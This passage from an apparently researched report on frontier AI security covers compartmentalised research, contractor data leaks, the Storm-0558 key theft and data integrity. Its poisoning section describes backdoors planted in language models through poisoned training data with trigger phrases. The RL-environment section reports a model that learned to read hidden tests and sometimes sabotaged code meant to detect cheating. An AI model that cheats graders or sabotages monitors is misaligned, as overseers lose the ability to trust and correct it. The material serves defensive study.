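| Bypassing access control | 3 | 2 | None |
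| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoning data so that a model later leaks insights |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees, elicitation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside and inside the building |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | None |

The mix of vectors changed more than the total number. The first four categories, which are mostly ordinary hacking, shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the number in the unusual access category tripled, mainly because of surveillance. An attacker may be able to learn an insight by glancing at a screen, but can't steal a terabyte of weights that way. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers who tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

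Elicitation means steering a friendly conversation so that someone gives away a secret without noticing. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts rated attacks that exploit people or the defender's mistakes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The examples include former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and staff who are tricked. An amateur could, for instance, learn from a former employee who is willing to talk. The rating probably doesn't extend to recruiting spies, since the experts in 2024 gave amateurs the lowest possible score for bribing an employee.

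### The five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights. Each level includes the ones below it and assumes that the developer also has the matching protection for weights.

| Level | Some of what it adds | How compartments work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models off the public internet, software that detects break-ins | There are none, so any employee who logs in can read any team's research |
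| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, company control of phones, exit procedures for departing staff | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives, background checks, alerts for unusual behavior | Each compartment has a code name and an access list, and software logs what passes between compartments |
| ISL4 | Production systems cut off from the internet, no Wi-Fi, soundproof rooms | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies |
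| ISL5 | Shielded buildings, government-style clearances, no remote work | Staff work in only one top compartment, and people carry data between compartments by hand |

RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

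At ISL2, the other team's leader gives Chen a summary. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged information. At ISL4, two people have to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique hidden mark, so if it leaks, investigators can trace it to her.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive.

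Compartments protect a recipe with many parts better than they protect a one-sentence trick. A summary of the recipe can answer Chen's question without revealing the parts. But if the answer is that the recipe works best with more code near the end, the summary reveals the whole trick.

### What research loses at the top two levels

At ISL4, researchers need approval for international travel and have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Researchers can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and they can't use another company's cloud-based coding assistant for sensitive work. At ISL5, they can't discuss insights outside approved areas, and the company may require them to live on site.

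ISL5 keeps people from working in two top compartments at once. The greatest loss is probably that researchers combine fewer ideas, since someone who understands both the optimizer and the data may notice something that neither team would see alone. RAND acknowledges that this restriction is particularly difficult for AI research.

Isolation could slow a developer's progress substantially. Suppose its methods normally improve threefold a year and isolation slows that progress by a third. They would then improve only about 2.1-fold, and after one year the developer would need 44 percent more computing power to get the same result than it would have needed without isolation. The one-third figure is invented for this example because RAND gives no estimate.

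The experts largely agreed that strong protection was necessary and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the price. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were cost-effective, while most from intelligence considered them essential against states. RAND thinks a company can probably reach ISL3 without changing drastically, but ISL4 and ISL5 might require government help and years of preparation.

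### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, a card that connects machines in its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The chip designs fall partly outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, but the software for running a large cluster is a good example of one.

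During this period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. Ding pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. In December 2023, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

Ding copied the files while still at Google, although RAND uses the case as an example of the risk from former employees. An exit interview would have come eight months after the last uploads. An alarm triggered by upload volume probably wouldn't have helped either, since 2,000 pages in a year is about 40 a week. Two ISL3 measures would have had a better chance: software that blocks uploads of sensitive files to personal accounts, and compartments that limit which documents an engineer can open.

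In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defense had argued Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. The trade-secret convictions stood, though Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

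*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

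Each trade-secret count carried a maximum sentence of ten years, which is unlikely to deter someone who expects to make a fortune from stolen technology. Even a disorganized thief managed to take 2,000 pages from one of the world's most experienced technology companies.

### Why a short list of crown jewels may not be enough

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company may not be able to rely on guarding a few obviously valuable assets, because an insight's value seems to have little to do with how easy it is to protect. Weights are valuable, but their large size helps the defender. The attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer architecture, is one of the most valuable insights in the field, yet someone could explain its core over the phone.

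Each ISL is a complete set of measures that a company applies to every insight it wants to protect at that level. RAND does not assign particular controls to particular types of insight, because the same insight can exist in several forms. A training recipe, for example, may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Encrypting the recipe protects the code and the document but does not stop those people from disclosing what they remember.

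This makes an asset-first approach difficult. An analyst can ask what the company must not lose, but the list could include hundreds of techniques and change every week. Finding everywhere those techniques are held is even harder. OCTAVE Allegro's list of containers helps because it includes people, but an analyst can't use it to predict where those people will talk. For insights, it makes more sense to start from the ways they leak, as RAND does.

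But RAND's method still needs a list. At ISL3, the company has to label documents by sensitivity and decide what belongs in each compartment, and RAND leaves the company to decide which insights matter. A practical compromise is to list research projects instead of individual insights. If the whole optimizer project is in one compartment, a new trick has some protection from the day someone thinks of it. However, the project's trivial results get the same protection, which can lead to over-classification.

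The list also becomes an asset, and RAND treats the key that links code names to their contents as sensitive because a spy could use it to see which team to approach.

### Secrecy and openness in research

RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share. The first argument for openness is that some insights don't give an advantage for long. Some are useful for only weeks before someone else discovers them or finds something better. Others become obvious once a product is on sale. RAND's example is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Rivals could see from the products that the idea worked, even if they didn't know how to train such a model.

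Published research also helps the companies that keep secrets. RAND's examples of important insights, including the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, come from published papers. This is partly because RAND could hardly list secret ones, but the examples still show how much AI developers have relied on work that others chose to share. Publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback gave rivals a better way to build products and gave every developer a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. If companies stopped publishing, they would repeat more of one another's failed experiments.

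RAND argues that stolen insights can help a rival make up for a shortage of chips. It points to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. However, the $5.6 million cost that DeepSeek reported covered only V3's final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also published technical reports on both models, so its American rivals could learn from its methods too.

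Misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy. Post-training and inference methods take few resources to apply, so a small group could use them to get more dangerous abilities out of a public model. A company can withhold such a method and publish it later if it proves harmless, but it can't undo publication.

The short shelf life of algorithmic insights is a good argument against spending heavily to protect one trick that gives a five-week advantage, but a weaker one when a spy could stay for years and pass on each new trick. A developer can reasonably keep its compartments permanently but let the restriction on each ordinary efficiency trick expire after a few months. Methods that could help someone build a weapon should stay restricted until someone has reviewed them, even if rivals have probably found them too.

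## Data contractors, preference data and reinforcement-learning environments

A developer that compartmentalizes its research can still reveal part of its know-how to a data contractor. To get human ratings or expert-written answers, the developer has to explain what it wants, and the contractor passes that explanation on to hundreds or thousands of temporary workers. The contractor may then hold both training data and a written account of what the developer is trying to improve.

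### Scale AI's public documents

Scale AI recruits people to write and rate training examples for AI developers. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale ran much of this work through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents about projects for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI.

At least seven of the documents were manuals that Google had marked confidential. They described weaknesses of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave workers instructions for correcting them. Documents for an xAI project included 700 conversation prompts on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. Meta's documents linked to audio clips of good and bad speech. Other files listed workers' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating.

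A competitor couldn't have built a model from these files, but could have learned what Bard did badly and how Meta wanted its products to sound. An intruder could have used the email addresses to pose as a project manager. The editing rights also put integrity at risk, because changing one manual could have altered the work of everyone who followed it. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the documents. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

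A search of Google's own storage would not have found Scale's copies. Workers who had left a project could keep using the link, whereas temporary access to weights at Anthropic ends automatically. Earlier that month, Meta had agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion, so a client was becoming part-owner of a company that held its competitors' documents.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a competitor of Scale, reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30, 2026, and downloaded data. The intruder got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to collect credentials, and that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

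Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code and databases. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included clients' datasets and details of their secret projects. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and even a few pages of grading instructions could be valuable to a rival.

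A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, but Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a client because of the breach. Both claims can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

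### Four kinds of data

The last column of the table is a judgment about which security goal usually matters more.

| Data | Who may hold it outside the developer | What a rival gains from theft | What tampering does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpora | Websites, licensors, dataset publishers | Less work collecting and cleaning data | Adds hidden behavior to the model | Integrity |
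| Preference data and grading instructions | Contractors and their workers | Ready-made examples and a definition of a good answer | Rewards the wrong answers | Confidentiality for instructions, integrity for written answers |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Specialist suppliers | Tasks and graders it can train on at once | Teaches the model to cheat | Integrity |
| Customers' conversations | Cloud companies, raters | Real requests and the model's answers | Skews later training | Confidentiality |

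### How few documents can poison a model

Much of a pretraining corpus is public text, so tampering is a greater threat to its owner than theft. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1 percent, that would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

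The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The documents taught a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at all four model sizes, although the documents made up a much smaller share of the larger datasets.

| Model size (weights) | Standard training data | Share taken up by 250 documents |
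|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to backdoor a model of any size tested. The team also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

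The experiment didn't show that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the backdoor made models write gibberish, a simple behavior that does little harm. The pretrained models did not go through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

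The team also put the documents directly into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. In its account of the work, Anthropic argues that this is the harder part, and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen it. That advantage depends on defenders knowing what to look for.

Later research has filled some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The poisoned models did as well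 as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer could not have detected the backdoor from those scores alone.

The 92.7 percent figure counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 tries works, so the rate for a single try could be as low as about 8 percent. The trigger in that test was text that could occur naturally on the victim's computer; with a rare string as the trigger, the result was 10.5 percent. The poisoned 0.1 percent of the data was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the attack sometimes worked on the largest model with only about 500,000 poisoned tokens.

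*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with size. Its attack used posts in public discussions to make models prefer one person, company or product over another. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-weight model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent. The difference may come from the type of attack. Clean post-training examples rarely contain a secret trigger, so they do little to remove the response to it, but they may well correct a general bias. Neither paper tested a model near frontier size.

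### Preference data and grading instructions

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a worker called Katya through two Mercor projects. In the first, hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client."

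A thief could train on the questions and answers immediately. The lists used for grading may be worth more, because a rival could apply them to its own model's answers to new questions. Each list is an algorithmic insight written as instructions, and the developer can't hide it from the people who have to apply it.

Preference comparisons are fairly hard to poison. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker had to corrupt about 5 percent of them for a backdoor to survive both reward-model training and the reinforcement learning that followed. That is 5,000 in a set of 100,000, which would take a worker who does 50 a day 100 working days. An attacker who took over many workers' accounts could do it faster.

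Written answers are more exposed because the model learns to imitate them directly. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000. The attack succeeded 38.8 percent of the time on average, and more than 70 percent of the time for 11 of the models in the most effective setup. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. A frontier developer would use a far larger training set, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that extra clean examples may not offer much protection.

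To catch dishonest or careless workers, a developer can give the same item to several people who don't know one another and mix in items whose correct rating it already knows. These checks work better for ratings than for long answers, because a long answer can be excellent apart from one planted sentence.

### Environments and hidden tests

In a typical coding environment, the agent must fix a bug in a program. A grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen and turns the results into a reward. Any developer with a model and enough chips could use a stolen environment immediately, since the grader can produce new rewards indefinitely. Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year.

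The tests have to stay secret from the model as well as from competitors. Suppose the grader checks whether a function returns the right totals for 20 invoices. If the model can open the test file, it can write a function that recognizes those 20 invoices and returns the expected totals. The model then gets the full reward, and training makes it more likely to look for the test file next time.

Someone who tampers with a grader can produce the same result by adding a shortcut that always passes. The damage may spread beyond coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat and trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating 12 percent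 of the time. Nobody had attacked these environments, but an attacker who weakened a grader might cause similar harm. This is the main reason to put integrity first, since a stolen environment helps a rival but doesn't damage the developer's own model.

Several precautions help:

- The grader runs on a separate machine after the agent has finished, under an account that the agent can't use.
- The developer records a hash of each grader and checks it before every training run.
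- Engineers regularly give the grader solutions they know to be wrong, to make sure it rejects them.
- The developer writes some extra tests that the supplier never sees.

The last precaution also reveals leaks. If a model passes 95 percent of the supplier's tests but only 60 percent of equally difficult tests written by the developer, it has probably seen the supplier's tests or learned to pass them without the skills they are meant to measure.

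### Customers' conversations

Chatbot conversations contain what users have said about their health, their work or their employer's code. A rival can also use them for distillation, as SenseTime reportedly did with the transcripts it bought.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and access keys. Anyone who found it could run commands on it, and so could have read, altered or deleted the records.

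Contractors may also see user conversations. In Katya's second project, workers rated what appeared to be real users' chats, many from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. On a Sunday evening, she received an invitation to an introductory meeting that began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, which left little time for vetting.

Training gives developers a reason to keep conversations longer. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats. If those users kept chatting at the same rate, a thief who broke in after five years would find about 60 times as many of their conversations as under the 30-day limit.

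Tampering with data becomes a concern once a developer trains on conversations or on users' reactions to them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering, and said that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Those ratings were honest, but coordinated accounts could submit misleading ones to try to change a model's behavior deliberately. Confidentiality is still the higher priority, because a developer can retrain a model but can't make a stolen conversation private again. The developer can limit the harm from a leak by removing names and account details before raters see a conversation, and by deleting conversations it no longer needs.

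### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

The contractor should start a provenance (chain-of-custody) record before the data reaches the developer. For a batch of ideal answers, the record might list the project, a code for each worker, the version of the instructions, the date, a signed hash of the files and the training runs that used them.

If a worker turns out to have planted harmful answers, the developer can use the worker codes to find everything that person wrote. As with other suppliers' files, checking the hash and signature won't detect the planted answers.

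Governments have recommended such records since 2025. The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, recommends that developers document at least the source of public training data, such as a page's web address, and the date and time they obtained it. The code explains that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

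In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, a guide with ten recommended practices. These include tracking data provenance in a signed, append-only log, checking hashes, signing trusted revisions of data, encrypting data and deleting it securely.

The guide also warns about datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the page that the dataset's curator checked. If the curator published a hash of each page, a developer can detect the replacement when it downloads the data. But the hash also changes when a page's owner corrects a spelling mistake, so rejecting every page whose hash has changed throws away a lot of harmless text.

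Outside material needs a record even when it isn't used for training. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a model may retrieve company documents or live data while answering a question. If that material is poisoned, it can affect the answer without changing the weights.

### Keeping contractors and clients apart

If Mercor's account of its breach is right, the most effective protection was that many clients kept the work on their own platforms. A developer can have contractors' workers log in to its system, show each person only the current task, and close the account when the project ends. The contractor then needs to hold little more than names and payment details. The developer has to run the platform but also gets its logs.

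Workers' computers remain a weakness. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, and a lawsuit alleges that the company shared data from contractors' computers with clients. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the second allegation is true, a client could have a competitor's secrets in its training data without having asked for them. A provenance record would help the client find them.

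Contractors also work for competing developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is also seeking business from Chinese AI developers. Staff also move between contractors. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleges that a former executive took more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, including strategies about a large customer.

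A developer can ask for separate staff, storage and encryption keys for its projects, and for the right to retrieve its data if the contractor changes owners. It can also split a sensitive project between two contractors. But raters who don't know what a project is for may make worse judgments, so this secrecy can lower the quality of the data.

### The SL5 draft's staging area

The draft standard for RAND's highest security level has the strictest rule on outside data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, require a developer to receive all such data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. The rule covers evaluation data, prompts, code, images and video as well as training text. The data then goes through these steps:

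1. It waits in the staging area while automated detectors look for poisoning and other malicious content.
2. Data that passes the screening can move to the internal systems.
3. Data that a detector flags or can't process stays in quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample of it, and decide whether to clear or reject it.

The draft's introduction says data stays isolated until it has completed both automated detection and human review. But the detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, so nobody has to review a poisoned page that the detectors miss.

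Reviewing every flagged page would be impractical. If a developer collects a billion web pages and the detectors flag 0.1 percent, reviewers would have a million pages to check. At one minute per page, that is about eight years of full-time work for one person.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that "robust adversarial content detection remains an open research problem" and that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require developers to invest in detection research, but don't know whether it will succeed. Even an imperfect detector has some value. If it catches 90 percent of poisoned pages, an attacker who plants 250 gets only 25 through, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker could respond by planting 2,500 pages, or by writing the kind that the detector always misses.

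A developer therefore has to plan for malicious data that gets through. If its records show that a poisoned batch entered a pretraining run in the eighth week, it can remove the batch and restart from a checkpoint saved in the seventh. This is a good reason to keep a few earlier checkpoints, despite the risk of theft.

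## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key and the systems that control access

Encryption, quarantine and approval rules depend on systems that control what each user may do. In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, linked the hackers to the Chinese government. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558.

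### What the key could open

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a digital pass that identifies their account. The identity system signs the token with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Anyone who has the secret key can therefore forge a token in another person's name and open their mailbox without their password.

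Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no alarm for old keys that were still active, so the stolen key still worked in 2023.

A consumer signing key should not have given access to business accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the mistake to 2018, when the company began publishing its consumer and business public keys in one list. Programs then had to check that a token's signature was valid and that the key that signed it was for the right kind of account. Microsoft's software library checked only the signature, but when the mail system switched to the combined list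 in 2022, its developers assumed the library checked both. An attacker with the consumer key could then open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

The hackers used this power selectively. They got into the 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

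### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft didn't detect the theft. The State Department's security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi." It had raised false alarms before, but when it went off in June 2023, the staff investigated and told Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had.

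Microsoft first suspected infected devices or stolen passwords. Ten days passed before it discovered that someone was forging tokens with its own key.

Nobody has publicly established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails) that staff had moved to a less secure network. Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct its account until March 2024. It still thought that staff errors had let the key out of the signing system and that the hackers had reached the key through an engineer's account, but it no longer had the logs to check. The Board also couldn't rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

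### Why a list of valuable files would have missed it

The value of a signing key becomes clear only when someone asks what it gives access to. The Board calls signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels," but an analyst listing Microsoft's valuable files would probably have thought of source code and customers' email. The stolen key took up a few kilobytes at most and contained nothing a spy would want to read. It was also old, due for retirement and meant only for consumer accounts.

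Asking that question might not have been enough, because an analyst who relied on Microsoft's design rules would have reached the wrong answer. The analyst would have had to sign a token for a test business account with the consumer key and check whether the mail system accepted it. An AI developer can run a similar test by signing a harmless file with each key its serving systems should reject, then checking whether those systems accept the file.

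The State Department couldn't have listed the key in its asset inventory, because the key belonged to its supplier, Microsoft. A developer that uses another company's login service has the same problem, but it can at least list the service and ask how the supplier stores and replaces its keys.

Storm-0558 appears to have been interested in keys for a long time. Investigators have linked it to the 2009 Operation Aurora attacks on Google and other companies, in which the intruders looked for where companies kept their login keys. They have also linked it to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA.

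### An AI developer's meta-assets

The signing key is a meta-asset, valued for the access it gives. A frontier developer has at least eight kinds.

| Meta-asset | What it does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Tells other systems who is logging in | Log in as any employee |
| Administrator accounts | Manage servers, storage and permissions | Give themselves access to the weights |
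| Cloud root credentials | Control everything in a rented cloud account | Copy or delete data and lock out the developer |
| Code-signing keys | Prove that an app comes from the developer | Pass off malware as the developer's app |
| Model-signing keys | Prove that a model passed its final approval | Make serving systems accept an altered model |
| Build system | Turns source code into working programs | Add hidden code to the training program |
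| Key-management hardware | Stores keys and uses them on request | Decrypt stolen copies of the weights |
| Backup systems | Copy data and restore it after a failure | Read the copies, delete them or restore altered ones |

A model-signing key doesn't let anyone read the weights, so an analyst who thinks only about theft will miss it.

### Tracing access back to the help desk

Crown Jewels Analysis finds assets whose failure would stop the mission. To find meta-assets, the analyst instead asks what could grant someone access to each crown jewel, then repeats the question for each answer until nothing new turns up.

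Suppose a developer keeps an unreleased model in a well-protected weight store. One chain might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who can grant access to the weight store? | Storage administrators |
| Who can make someone a storage administrator? | Identity administrators, who control group membership in the identity provider |
| What would let an outsider log in as an identity administrator? | A new password and a newly registered security key |
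| Who can issue those? | The help desk |
| Who can get the help desk to do it? | Anyone who convincingly poses as an administrator locked out of their account |

Help desk staff may work for an outside company and not know that the security of the weights depends on them. Requiring physical security keys doesn't prevent this attack, because the caller can ask the help desk to register a replacement key.

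A complete search has to follow every answer at each step. If three things controlled each item, five steps would identify 363 meta-assets. In practice, the chains overlap and often loop. For example, the build system may install the identity provider's software, while the identity provider controls who can log in to the build system. Items that appear in many chains are good ones to protect first.

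Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* warns that most large organizations have thousands of these relationships and that attackers often explore them with automated tools. Defenders can also use software to trace recorded permissions, but it won't show what a help-desk worker might do for a persuasive caller, so they also need to ask people how they handle lost passwords and emergencies.

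### As much protection as the most valuable thing it opens

A meta-asset needs at least as much protection as the most valuable thing it gives access to. Microsoft calls this the clean source principle, which requires anything that controls an object to be at least as trustworthy as the object. NIST applies the same logic in its rule for password files.

In the example, the help desk would need the same protection as the weight store, which would be expensive and would probably inconvenience anyone who forgets a password. It is cheaper for the developer to remove the help desk's power to reset administrators' accounts and require an administrator who loses a security key to appear in person before two colleagues. The help desk then needs only enough protection for the accounts it can still reset.

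The rule sets a minimum, because a key that opens many assets may need more protection than any one of them. The power to open every mailbox, for example, was worth more than any single mailbox. But if the developer applies the rule before cutting unnecessary links, much of the company could end up in the highest protection tier, with the usual problems of over-classification.

### Microsoft's tiers

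Microsoft applied this thinking to its customers' networks in its administrative tier model. Petri's *Why You Should Use Microsoft’s Active Directory Administrative Tier Model* describes the three tiers as buffer zones that separate different kinds of administration. Microsoft designed the model for Windows networks on a company's own premises, and its *Design an enterprise access architecture* adapts the model to cloud services and AI agents. The last column of the table applies the model to an AI developer.

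| Original tier | Current equivalent | Examples at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane, which decides who gets access | Identity provider, key-management hardware |
| Tier 1 | Management plane and data/workload plane | Deployment tools, training cluster, weight store |
| Tier 2 | Ordinary access by people and software | Employees' laptops, customers' connections |

An administrator must not use a Tier 0 account on a Tier 2 laptop, because malware on the laptop could steal the login and take over everything the account controls. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* therefore recommends separate accounts and devices for administration that are not used for email or web browsing. Administrators should also get extra rights only when they need them, much as Anthropic's staff get temporary access to weights.

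The tiers rank systems by how much of the network they control, not by how valuable their contents are, so the weight store is in the same tier as an ordinary business application. A developer should therefore assign the weight store separate administrators and devices, so that someone who takes over the payroll system can't use the same account to reach the weights. The build system belongs in Tier 0 if it can change the identity provider's software.

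Microsoft's own experience shows how hard it is to keep tiers apart. In 2021, Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had acquired. According to the Board, Microsoft believes the hackers had infected the device before the acquisition. After the acquisition, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. If Microsoft's leading theory about the key is right, an ordinary corporate account could reach a Tier 0 secret.

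### Making a stolen key less useful

The Board recommended several practices that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. At least one major cloud company already used each of them. The last column again gives possible equivalents for an AI developer.

| Practice | Effect on the 2016 key | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace keys often and automatically | The key would have expired years earlier | Set an end date for every model-signing key |
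| Use separate keys for separate customers | The key would have opened far fewer accounts | Encrypt each model with its own key |
| Record every token and check the record on use | Forged tokens would have had no record | Check each model signature against a log of approved releases |
| Keep keys in isolated hardware | The key would have been harder to copy | Let the promotion program request signatures without seeing the key |

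Isolated hardware prevents an intruder from taking the signing key and using it after the break-in ends. But an intruder who controls a program that is allowed to use the hardware can still request signatures during the break-in.

In *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft reported that it had moved its token-signing keys for both consumer and business accounts into protected hardware and automated their replacement. By November 2025, about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens ran in confidential computing environments, according to Microsoft.

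### OpenAI replaces its signing certificate twice

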